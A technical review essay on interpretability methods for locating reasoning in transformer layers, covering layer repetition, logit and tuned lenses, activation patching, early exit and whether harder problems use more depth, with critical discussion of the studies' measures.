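If the middle layers contain a block that does the reasoning, running it twice might improve the model's answers. David Noel Ng tried this in 2024 by repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing its weights. The modified model ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ng had chosen the layers using separate tests of arithmetic and emotional understanding, so the result didn't come from tuning the model to the leaderboard.

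*How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (Ng, writing as dnhkng, 2026) reports that only repeating blocks of about seven layers improved the model. Repeating a single layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concluded that training creates circuits that have to run as a whole.

A follow-up on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B undermines that last point. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, searched thousands of arrangements using 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios, then retested 397 of them on 120 questions and 139 scenarios. Four gave the best trade-offs between score and added size:

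| Repeated layers | Added size | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the combined gain from repeating eight layers. Ng takes these results as support for a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34, but if that circuit had to run as a whole, repeating only one of its layers shouldn't give most of the benefit.

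The tests provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning. The arithmetic questions involve square roots, cube roots and products, and most of the gain is in judging emotions. The initial search also overstated the benefits. Its best single block, layers 24 to 34, had a combined gain of 0.21 on the small tests. That block isn't among the best trade-offs on the larger tests, so its gain there was apparently no more than 0.129, the gain from the smaller block covering layers 26 to 33.

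Hobbyists have reported similar improvements. *One Layer, +12%* describes tests of 667 configurations on small models. The pseudonymous developer xlayn, in *LLM Circuit Finder*, reports that repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on a logical deduction test from 0.22 to 0.76. But 0.22 is suspiciously low for a model of this size, so the repetition might have fixed a simpler problem, such as how the model formatted its answers.

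Repeating layers outside the middle can help too. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that running the initial attention layers one or two extra times often improved performance, with or without further training. Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers and found that benchmark scores improved when the blocks were 80% to 90% of the way through the model, which they attribute to sharper predictions. If early, middle and late repeats can all help, an improvement from repeating the middle layers is poor evidence that reasoning happens there.

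A repeated layer may add nearly the same update the second time, which would mainly double the update's strength rather than perform a new step. A useful control would be to double the update without running the layer again. If that gave the same improvement, a second round of reasoning would not be needed to explain it.

### How far up the middle goes

The word "middle" covers quite different parts of the stack in these studies:

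| What the researchers found | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract concepts readable with the Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.38–0.92 |
| Intermediate values 21 and 42 in a sum | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.71 and 0.79 |
| Roughly level probe accuracy for the next move | gpt-oss-20b | 0.46–0.83 |
| Largest of the four best blocks to repeat | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41–0.53 |

Almost four-fifths of the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 lies in the second half of the network, which Csordás and colleagues associate with refinement. The workspace also covers nearly half of the zone that Chen and colleagues count as deep, which starts at 0.85 of the network's depth. The deep-thinking ratio counts a prediction that settles at 0.88 the same as one that settles at 0.95. If other models had the same boundaries as Sonnet 4.5, the first would settle while abstract concepts were still active, and the second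 would settle in the layers that mainly prepare the next word.

The boundaries probably vary, though. In gpt-oss-20b, the deep zone is layers 21 to 24, just above the range where Dimofte and colleagues found probe accuracy roughly constant. To compare the accounts properly, researchers would need to locate the band and measure settling depth in the same model on the same problems.

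## Can a layer's readout show when the work is done?

All three accounts rely on readouts from intermediate layers. A late change in a readout shows that the reasoning happened late only if the readout detects an answer as soon as the model has computed it, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

### An answer stored where the output step doesn't look

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", and its residual stream holds only two numbers. The output step ignores the second number. It uses the first as the score for "yes" and always gives "no" a score of zero. A middle layer works out that the answer is "yes" and stores this as (0, 3). For "no", it would have stored (0, −3). The last layer moves the second number into the first position, which here means adding (3, −3). Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives:

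| Point in the stack | Vector | Lens probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the middle layer | (0, 0) | 50% |
| After the middle layer | (0, 3) | 50% |
| After the last layer | (3, 0) | 95% |

The middle layer fixes the answer. Replacing (0, 3) with (0, −3) at that point would make the model output "no", whereas the last layer applies the same operation whatever the question is. The prediction seems to settle in the last layer because the lens shows a tie until then. A different model, whose last layer did all the computation, could produce the same three readings.

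*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that real models can have this kind of mismatch because only their last few layers have to align with the output step. The deep-thinking ratio of Chen and colleagues has the same problem because it uses the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues found two signs of mismatch. One is drift in Pythia 12B, where the directions in which the vectors vary most differed more between layers that were farther apart. This held even after they removed two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison.

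The logit lens is also biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model's output does, and others far less. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. GPT-Neo's bias lasts until the end of the network, where it has to disappear because the last readout is the model's output. The readout must therefore change late in the network, even for tokens that are easy to predict.

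### Translating each layer before reading it

The tuned lens is Belrose and colleagues' remedy. It gives every layer a trained matrix A(l) and a trained vector b(l), which convert that layer's vector into the form the output step expects:

tuned lens(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

Training keeps the model's weights fixed. It runs text through the model and adjusts A(l) and b(l) until the readout at layer l is as close as possible to the model's final output, measured by KL divergence. In the example above, training would make the middle layer's matrix swap the two numbers, turning (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the lens would give "yes" 95% at that layer.

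The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the tuned lens relies on features the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the vector. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

However, the training target creates the opposite problem. It trains the lens to use anything that predicts the final output, even if the model has not yet turned it into an answer. Suppose (0, 3) stands for "spider", and a later layer still has to recall how many legs a spider has. If the training text often links spiders with eight, the lens can learn to turn "spider" into "eight" itself, and so show an answer the model has not computed. This is probably why Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned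 lens tends to skip hidden steps. The risk should be greatest for simple recall, because one matrix can link each concept to a word but can't, for example, multiply two numbers in the vector.

The early guesses that Gupta and colleagues saw with the tuned lens raise a similar doubt. Those guesses are common words, whereas the logit lens mostly shows rare words in the same layers. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens here, which is reasonable because the logit lens decodes early layers badly. But if a tuned lens could get no information from a vector, it would do best by giving the model's average output, which also favours common words. The early guesses might therefore come from the lens rather than from the layers it is reading.

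A related worry is that the lens favours common words merely because they appeared more often in its training. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which makes that explanation less likely, though they tested only one word.

### One prediction, several settling depths

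The logit lens can place the end of the work too late, and the tuned lens can place it too early. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two readouts of the same vector can differ. Its method sends an intermediate vector through the model's own remaining layers but limits how much information those layers can bring in from other tokens. Order 0 replaces the real attention output with a typical one. Order 1 lets the token attend to earlier tokens but blocks further exchange among those tokens. Order 2 allows one more round of exchange.

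They applied these readouts and two lenses to 8,128 token positions in Wikipedia text. The table gives the average relative depth from which each readout's top token matched the model's and continued to match it in all later layers. The last row is true by definition.

| Readout | What it does with the remaining layers | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Leaves them out | 0.97 | 0.89 |
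| Jacobian lens | Replaces them with one average matrix | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Order 0 | Runs them with typical attention outputs | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Order 1 | Runs them with one round of attention | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Order 2 | Runs them with two rounds of attention | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Full model | Runs them unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The more of the remaining work a readout does, the earlier the prediction seems to settle, so these depths aren't better and worse estimates of one true depth. A depth of 0.18 at order 1 means that SmolLM3's later layers could usually reach the same word without much further exchange among the earlier tokens. It doesn't mean that the model had finished by then, because the readout still ran the later layers. Before saying when a model has finished, a researcher has to decide which remaining steps count as work and which only put the answer into words.

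One of Gu and colleagues' examples is the text "A review of Boulter's performance in The", which OLMo3-7B continues with "Guardian" (29%) or "Times" (22%) as its top two choices. They checked every fourth of the model's 32 layers. The logit lens ranked "Guardian" first from layer 24, the Jacobian lens from layer 20 and the order-1 readout from layer 16. At layer 12, the order-1 readout ranked "Times" first. The logit lens suggests that the model reaches its choice three-quarters of the way through its layers, after a run of word fragments such as "orem" and "odor", but the order-1 readout suggests that newspaper names were already candidates before the halfway point.

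A better translation for each layer would not fully solve the problem, because the right translation also depends on the text. For individual tokens, Gu and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the token's final score fastest. Halfway through the layers, this direction varied so much between passages that no fixed direction could have an average cosine similarity with it above 0.30 in SmolLM3 or 0.35 in OLMo3. This limit applies to every lens that uses one matrix per layer, including the tuned lens, but a lens can still predict the final word well without matching these directions.

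The mismatch also grows with training. In SmolLM3, the logit lens agreed with the model's top choice on 21% of tokens at the first checkpoint tested and 4% in the finished base model, averaged over layers. In OLMo3, agreement fell from 27% to 15%. The order-1 readout stayed at about 85% or higher throughout. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to middle layers moving away from the output step's coordinates. They measured this only during base-model training, but it adds to the doubt that the later settling Hu and Meng and colleagues saw in models with further training reflects longer thinking.

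### Which comparisons survive a change of lens

If changing the lens shifted every prediction by the same number of layers, comparisons between tokens would still be valid, and in some cases they are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens settled later than common ones in five Pythia models under both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The gap under the tuned lens was between 0.73 and 1.25 times the gap under the logit lens. In a 12-layer model examined in *Darkness Visible* (2026), next-token accuracy passed half its final value only one layer earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also reports little difference between the lenses in an exploratory check on yes/no questions.

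Belrose and colleagues found a less reassuring case. They asked whether examples that Pythia 12B took longer to learn during training also settled in later layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
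| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| Do these two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 0.585 | −0.340 |

Pythia did poorly on both tasks where the sign flipped. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, it scored 53%. The order in which a model learns examples may not mean much if it never learns the task. Still, someone who used only the logit lens on QQP would have concluded that examples learned later in training settle in earlier layers.

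Even the more reliable lens gives only a weak signal of whether an answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models and several datasets. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. Chen and colleagues found instead that late settling correlated with correct answers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first is about the layer where a model commits to an answer and the second is about the share of late-settling tokens in a long piece of reasoning. But late settling clearly doesn't mean the same thing in every task.

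### Readable is not the same as used

A good readout shows only that a vector contains some information. Barez and colleagues note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in models, but warn that its presence supports only limited conclusions. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Overthinking the Truth* that the logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because it reads along directions that the model's own output step uses. This makes a positive result more convincing, but the logit lens can miss an answer encoded along other directions.

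The clearest demonstration of the gap comes from a vision model, not a language model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. It gives its answer from a summary token, which collects information from the patches of the image. They trained probes to recover the count at each layer and used activation patching to see which vectors changed the answer:

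| Part of the vision model | Can a probe recover the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |
| Patches with a shape, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patches with a shape, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |

Replacing the summary token's vector in the middle layers made no difference, although the probe results alone might suggest that the count was complete at that token by then. Huang and Chang suggest that the token was still receiving information from the shapes, which would overwrite the replacement. If so, the failed patch shows only that the model didn't depend on the earlier count, not that the count was useless. The last row is less surprising, since few layers remain in which the patches could affect the summary token.

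In the small looped models of Liang and colleagues, a result could stay readable after it stopped being usable. The models also marked their inputs as used. One model applied a list of relations in order, one per loop. When the researchers replaced the vector for the relation it was about to use with that relation's vector from two loops later, the model reached the right next entity only 9.4% of the time. Adding one fixed direction to the later vector restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without the swap, so that vector still held the relation along with a mark that it had been used. Adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

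Evidence from ordinary language models supports the same conclusion. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a particular answer. On analogies in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked best at layer 24, the same layer where the logit lens showed the answer most strongly. The tuned lens showed it most strongly at layer 21, where steering had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. The tuned lens showed answers earlier, but the cruder logit lens was better for choosing which layer to steer in this model.

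Gu and colleagues tested whether layers that change the logit lens readout more also contribute more to the model's prediction. They removed one layer's update at one token, let the rest of the model run and measured how far the predicted token's score fell. They then compared this drop with how much the update had changed the same token's score under the logit lens. The average correlation was 0.08 in SmolLM3 and 0.14 in OLMo3, against 0.88 and 0.90 for their order-1 readout. So a large jump in the logit lens at some layer is almost no evidence that the layer contributed much. The test used ordinary Wikipedia text, and the lens might do better on the key tokens of a reasoning problem, but anyone who uses it to locate thinking would need to show that.

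Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens and activation patching agreed on multiple-choice questions in three models, but in Llama3-8B the lens showed the switch between the two stages too late, after the model's behaviour under patching had already changed. Their rule counted the sentiment task's options as ready only when "positive" and "negative" held the top two places, and "neutral", which wasn't an option, often took one of them.

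### Stopping early as a practical test

Early exit uses a layer's readout to decide when to stop. If a readout that takes little compute shows that the model has finished, stopping there should give the same token as running every layer and save computation.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), by Schuster and colleagues (2022), tested three rules for stopping before the final layer. The model could stop when its top token was far enough ahead of the runner-up, when its vector had almost stopped changing between layers, or when a small trained classifier predicted that the current top token would match the final layer's. Schuster and colleagues set the threshold for stopping so that the finished text would stay within a chosen tolerance of the full model's.

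In LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al., 2024), the first few layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them together. The model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch. Because the later layers check the drafts, the method doesn't need a test for when each token is ready. The later layers still run, but checking several tokens at once is faster than producing them one by one.

Both methods train the model so that its early layers work with the output step. CALM adds up the prediction errors at all layers, and LayerSkip also drops layers at random during training, later ones more often. In the two-number example, this would push the middle layer to store "yes" as (3, 0) instead of (0, 3). A successful exit from such a model therefore shows what early layers can learn to do, but not that an ordinary model had the answer there in a readable form. Belrose and colleagues similarly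 say that methods which change the training can't be used to analyse existing models.

Stopping early seems to gain little in models without such training. Gu and colleagues tried a simple rule that stops once the top token's probability passes a threshold, set so that the prediction agrees with the full model's 95% of the time. With the logit lens, the rule skipped on average none of SmolLM3's layers and 4% of OLMo3's, or just over one layer out of 32. The Jacobian lens did no better. With the order-1 readout, the rule could stop with 45% of SmolLM3's layers and 42% of OLMo3's remaining, but this saves no computation because that readout runs the later layers anyway.

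This helps to explain why Wei and colleagues found fewer opportunities for early exit in newer models. If training moves the middle layers' representations away from the coordinates the output step uses, a simple readout will fail more often even when the model reaches its answer at the same depth. Newer models may instead need more layers to reach an answer for each token, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from a failed early exit alone.

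The savings from early exits tend to come from easy words. Gupta and colleagues found that the top token read out at layer 10 of Pythia-6.9B was almost twice as likely to match the model's final top token for function words and punctuation as for other words.

Long reasoning is a harder test than Wikipedia text, because the model has to build on its own output. At 95% agreement, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens would contain about 1,000 tokens that the full model would not have chosen. Many would be harmless changes of wording, but one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. Checking the drafts, as LayerSkip does, avoids this at the cost of running the later layers again. (In work on reasoning models, "early exit" can also mean cutting the written reasoning short, which saves tokens and has nothing to do with where in the stack an answer forms.)

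### When the late layers overturn a correct answer

Even when late layers do real work, they can make the answers worse, as they did in experiments by Halawi and colleagues.

"Overthinking the Truth" gave models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading version, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so all the positive reviews might be labelled "negative". The experiment covered 14 datasets and used the logit lens to read out the answer at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, accuracy with right labels and accuracy with wrong labels diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept rising with right labels and fell with wrong ones.

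Because the logit lens leaves out all later layers, these are also the answers of a shortened model. For GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues also deleted only parts of the layers after layer 16:

| Deleted after layer 16 | Accuracy after wrong examples | Accuracy after correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

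Attention in the late layers causes nearly all the damage, and the researchers traced much of it to particular attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. These heads attend to earlier examples of the same kind as the new item and copy their labels. Removing five of them narrowed the gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 39% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

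GPT-J is the strongest case. When the prompt contained wrong examples, deleting the late layers raised accuracy by less than three points in GPT2-XL and by less than one point in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error. But Llama2-7B was more accurate on all 14 datasets when its answer was read at layer 19 instead of the final layer, and Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in three models where the logit lens doesn't work.

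Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, but the late layers may be working as trained. A language model learns to continue text, and after 40 examples with swapped labels, another swapped label is a sensible continuation, even though the answer is false.

Either way, the model is copying, and its final answer becomes the top prediction only in the later layers. If a measure treats later settling as harder thinking, a copied wrong label would tend to score higher than the correct answer it replaced.

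## Do harder problems use more of the layers?

A model settling on a token only in its later layers is weak evidence of effort. Comparing easy problems with hard ones is a fairer test. If later computation is deeper reasoning, the layers that matter for the answer should be later for harder problems.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, which is an average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters:

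d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Both sums run over all the layers, and e(l) is the importance of layer l. They measure importance with their layer-skipping test for future tokens, separating earlier from later tokens at some point in the answer. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2.0. If a harder problem raised the top layer's importance from 1 to 4, the score would rise to about 2.5.

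The test used 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain together up to four facts, or hops. The score for Llama 3.1 70B didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The 8B version and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

Csordás and colleagues also tested, on individual prompts, up to which layer the model still needs each token's vector, as they did with their small arithmetic models. If a model solved 5 + 7 − 2 + 4 by keeping a running total, it should need the later numbers until later layers. But on a basic arithmetic question, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens about equally until the middle of the network, and none of them much after that. They take this as a sign that the model isn't composing intermediate results. The result is good evidence against a running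 total, but a model could also compose intermediate results by adding the numbers in pairs, and then it would need them all at about the same time.

Because the depth score is an average, it can't detect a range of layers that widens evenly in both directions. A problem that uses layers 30 to 50 equally and one that uses layers 20 to 60 equally both score 40. Csordás and colleagues also plotted importance layer by layer, which would show such widening, and saw no increase in the importance of deeper layers. A bigger limitation is that e(l) counts only effects on later tokens. If the top layers contribute more to the token the model is about to write, and nothing later reads the result from the residual stream, the score stays the same.

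### Models that learned to use more depth

By contrast, all the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps of a calculation, most clearly MoEUT, the design that reuses its layers. Every model still got one of the four hand-inspected examples wrong, so extra depth didn't guarantee a right answer. Training on the answers alone increased depth use and improved accuracy on problems longer than those in training. On long multiplications and divisions, accuracy rose from 41% to 48% in the ordinary transformer and from 36% to 63% in MoEUT.

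Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, had much less effect. After 10,000 steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B seemed to use its later layers far more, judging by the largest effect over 20 examples. But when Csordás and colleagues looked at single examples, the change appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, give a clearer example of models using more layers for harder problems. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain two, three or four of them. The models had to answer in one pass, and the test questions combined facts in ways the training questions hadn't. In a model that learned four-hop questions, each intermediate person in the chain could be read from a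 deeper layer than the one before, and the number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes the same order in a small looped model, which starts the second hop at layer 6, after identifying the linking entity.

Training this ability took a lot of data. On the larger of two sets of facts, Yao and colleagues needed 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. Most of these questions were needed because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When they fixed the first two relations and varied only the last two, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops too. Ordinary text may contain too few examples of most combinations for a general-purpose model to learn chains like these. If so, Llama's depth scores could be flat because the model never learned this skill, rather than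 because transformers can't learn it.

### Measuring 12 Qwen models on three tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended the comparison in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (December 2025). They tested Qwen 2.5 models in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and the 2024 AIME (a math contest).

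Their "effective depth" is the layer at which a model seems to switch from building up features to refining its prediction. They locate it in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between the updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive

- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its highest value

- the first layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five exceeds 0.3

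The results for the 14B models, which have 48 layers, are typical. Each cell gives the layer for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME in that order.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 14B | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Instruction-tuned | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |

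At this size, the reasoning-trained model never switches later than the base model. At the other sizes, it switches later in some cases and earlier in others. Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that such models reason better because they write more, not because they do deeper work on each token. Meng and colleagues found later settling in models trained with reinforcement learning, but they measured when the lens became confident. The Qwen models here were also trained differently, by imitating another model's reasoning.

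Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* by disabling one layer at a time. Mathematical performance depended most on layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and on layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. These layers stayed critical after instruction tuning, imitation of a stronger model and reinforcement learning, and the same layers were critical at all five difficulty levels of the MATH500 benchmark.

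Effective depth as a share of total layers also stayed roughly constant across model sizes. This may be mostly a result of training. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), small transformers of different depths learned the same artificial data, and each spread the same computation over all its layers, as long as it had enough of them. If large language models do this too, the ratio would be similar at every size, whether or not a given model uses more of its layers for harder problems.

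"Roughly constant" is a fair description across tasks, but the cosine measure shows a small difference. It put the switch one to four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, and at the same layer in the other five. GSM8K and AIME are both mathematics but differ greatly in difficulty, and from GSM8K to AIME the switch moved later in three models, earlier in four and not at all in five. The small shift therefore seems to come from the change of subject rather than from difficulty.

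These measures are rough, as Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge. For the smallest reasoning-trained model, the KL rule gives layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME, but layer 1 on GSM8K. A likely cause is that the rule's threshold is half the highest divergence. If the divergence spikes at the start, it can drop below that threshold at the next layer while the prediction is still far from settled.

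Some measures can hardly detect adaptation at all. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses a uniform depth regardless of how complex a problem is. They define depth as

D = 0.4 × (share of layers with above-median activity) + 0.3 × (share of layers with a top-quarter jump in activity) + 0.3 × (spread of activity)

Half of the layers are above the median by definition, so the first term is always 0.2. About a quarter of the jumps (seven in a 28-layer model) are in the top quarter by definition, so the second term is always 0.075. Only the spread can vary. More than 90% of the scores fell within a range of 0.01, but a score built this way would look uniform even if the important layers shifted earlier or later in the model.

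### Family chains with one-word answers

To control difficulty and measurement more tightly, Curth and colleagues generated 100 family stories for each chain length from two to ten relations. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model must complete with one of 14 family words. Because the answer is a single token, the model can't write out its working, and the researchers know exactly where to look for it.

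They read the last token with the logit lens in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In four of the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), the right answer began to rank first several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it started to rise at the same layer for every chain length, though those models answered poorly overall.

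The gap in the larger models fits the idea that harder problems need more layers, but a weaker signal would produce the same gap. Suppose the right answer is two points behind its main rival at layer 20. If it gains one point per layer on its rival in an easy story and half a point per layer in a hard one, it catches up at layer 22 in the easy story and layer 24 in the hard one. The layers could be doing the same work in both stories, but less successfully in the hard one. Comparing stories that the model answers correctly with similar confidence would help separate these explanations.

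Activation patching gives a different view of the same problem. Curth and colleagues started with stories in which everyone is a sibling, so the answer is "brother" or "sister". They changed one relation, for example to "father", which makes the answer "uncle" or "aunt". Then they ran the changed story while restoring a single vector from the original, at one layer and one token, and measured how far the old answer came back:

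recovery = [D(patched) − D(changed)] / [D(original) − D(changed)]

D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If D is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Negative recoveries count as zero.

Restoring the vector at the changed word works only until the information has moved to other tokens, and restoring it at the last token works only once the information has arrived there. In the layers between, the model moves the information and combines it with the rest of the story.

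In longer stories, information in these pretrained models generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, though this didn't recur in stories that mixed different kinds of relation. Starting earlier may well count as using more of the layers, which is how Curth and colleagues describe it. But the change is in the early and middle layers, so it doesn't support reading late activity as a sign of difficulty. The test includes any story where changing a relation changed the model's answer, even if both answers were wrong, so it measures how information moves rather than whether the model reasons correctly.

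On ten-relation stories, the lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers, but only 10% of the time at its final layer. The top token there was often a blank line of underscores, so the model seems to have replaced a family word with the start of a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues think accuracy dropped partly because the model's later training tuned it to a particular prompt format, which they didn't use. A settling-depth measure would record a late change on a hard problem, even though the change made the answer worse.

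### What fine-tuning on the task changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so the models couldn't memorise particular families. They trained some models with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and others with LoRA, which here adds small trained corrections to the attention weights only.

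| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories of the lengths seen in training | Solves them | Solves them |
| Longer stories, with 11 to 15 relations | Still solves them | Gets worse |
| Layer where the lens shows the right answer | About the same for short and long chains | Later for long chains, especially in larger models |
| Range of layers that pass information between tokens | Wider for long chains | Wider for long chains, and wider overall |
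| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

The fully fine-tuned models adapt their depth most clearly, but they also lose the ability to model ordinary language. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model can't devote all its layers to one task because it needs some for other jobs, such as assembling word pieces in the early layers. They also suggest that the fully fine-tuned models fail on longer chains because they already use all their depth on the lengths they trained on.

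That explanation is plausible, but it is hard to rule out simple damage to the models. Training every weight for 20 passes over 1,000 stories destroyed their general language ability and could have made their solutions brittle for reasons unrelated to depth. The longer stories may also be easier than their length implies. All the families span three generations, so a story with 15 relations must include many siblings, and adding a sibling often leaves the answer unchanged. The LoRA models may have benefited from this.

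The LoRA results are a problem for measuring effort with the logit lens. These models solved chains of very different lengths, but the lens showed the answer becoming readable at about the same depth for all of them. Patching showed that the models started mixing information earlier and finished later when the chain was long. An average like the depth score could also fail to reflect this change, since a range that grows at both ends can keep the same midpoint.

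Both kinds of fine-tuned model also began combining relations before the question, at the tokens for later family words in the story. Part of the chain is therefore finished before the last token, so a readout at that token alone can't show how many layers the whole chain took.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and the model uses ten more layers than usual on five of them. The average rises by only a quarter of a layer. Curth and colleagues think this dilution hid the effect from Hu, Zhou and Zhang. The choice of measure also matters. When Curth and colleagues applied the cosine and update-size measures to their own stories, the pretrained models showed only small and inconsistent differences between chain lengths. The result was clearer in the fine-tuned models, where longer chains brought updates that were less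 similar to the existing stream. So these measures can detect strong adaptation but seem to miss weaker forms.

Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over tokens, which avoids dilution but doesn't measure how many tokens rely on a layer. An easy problem with one token that relies heavily on a layer scores the same as a hard problem with 20 such tokens.

Difficulty labels are another problem, because people and models don't find the same things hard. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested four models on a mathematics collection with five difficulty levels. Llama 3.2 3B was right 23.2% of the time on level 3 and 25.8% on level 5. Level 5 wasn't harder for that model, so there is no reason to expect the model to use more layers on it. A problem can also be hard because it needs an obscure fact or a long solution, neither of which requires a longer chain of steps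 in a single pass.

Counting hops is more objective, but a model may not reason through each hop. Liu and colleagues, who used the same MQuAKE dataset as Csordás and colleagues, found that final answers became readable before the linking facts. They think the model can sometimes pick its answer from this early recall without working through the chain. To test this, they corrupted early-layer activity at the last few tokens of the question. In GPT-J, this did more damage than corrupting the subject of the question, and the damage grew with the number of hops. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B. So at least in a weaker model, a question with more hops can depend more on a shortcut, and its depth score might stay flat or even fall.

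Models also get many hard questions wrong. Among the four-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B knew every component fact, it answered 275 correctly and 397 incorrectly. Csordás and colleagues drew their 20 examples per level at random. If the harder levels include many questions that the model never worked through, their depth scores are weak evidence of how it solves hard questions.

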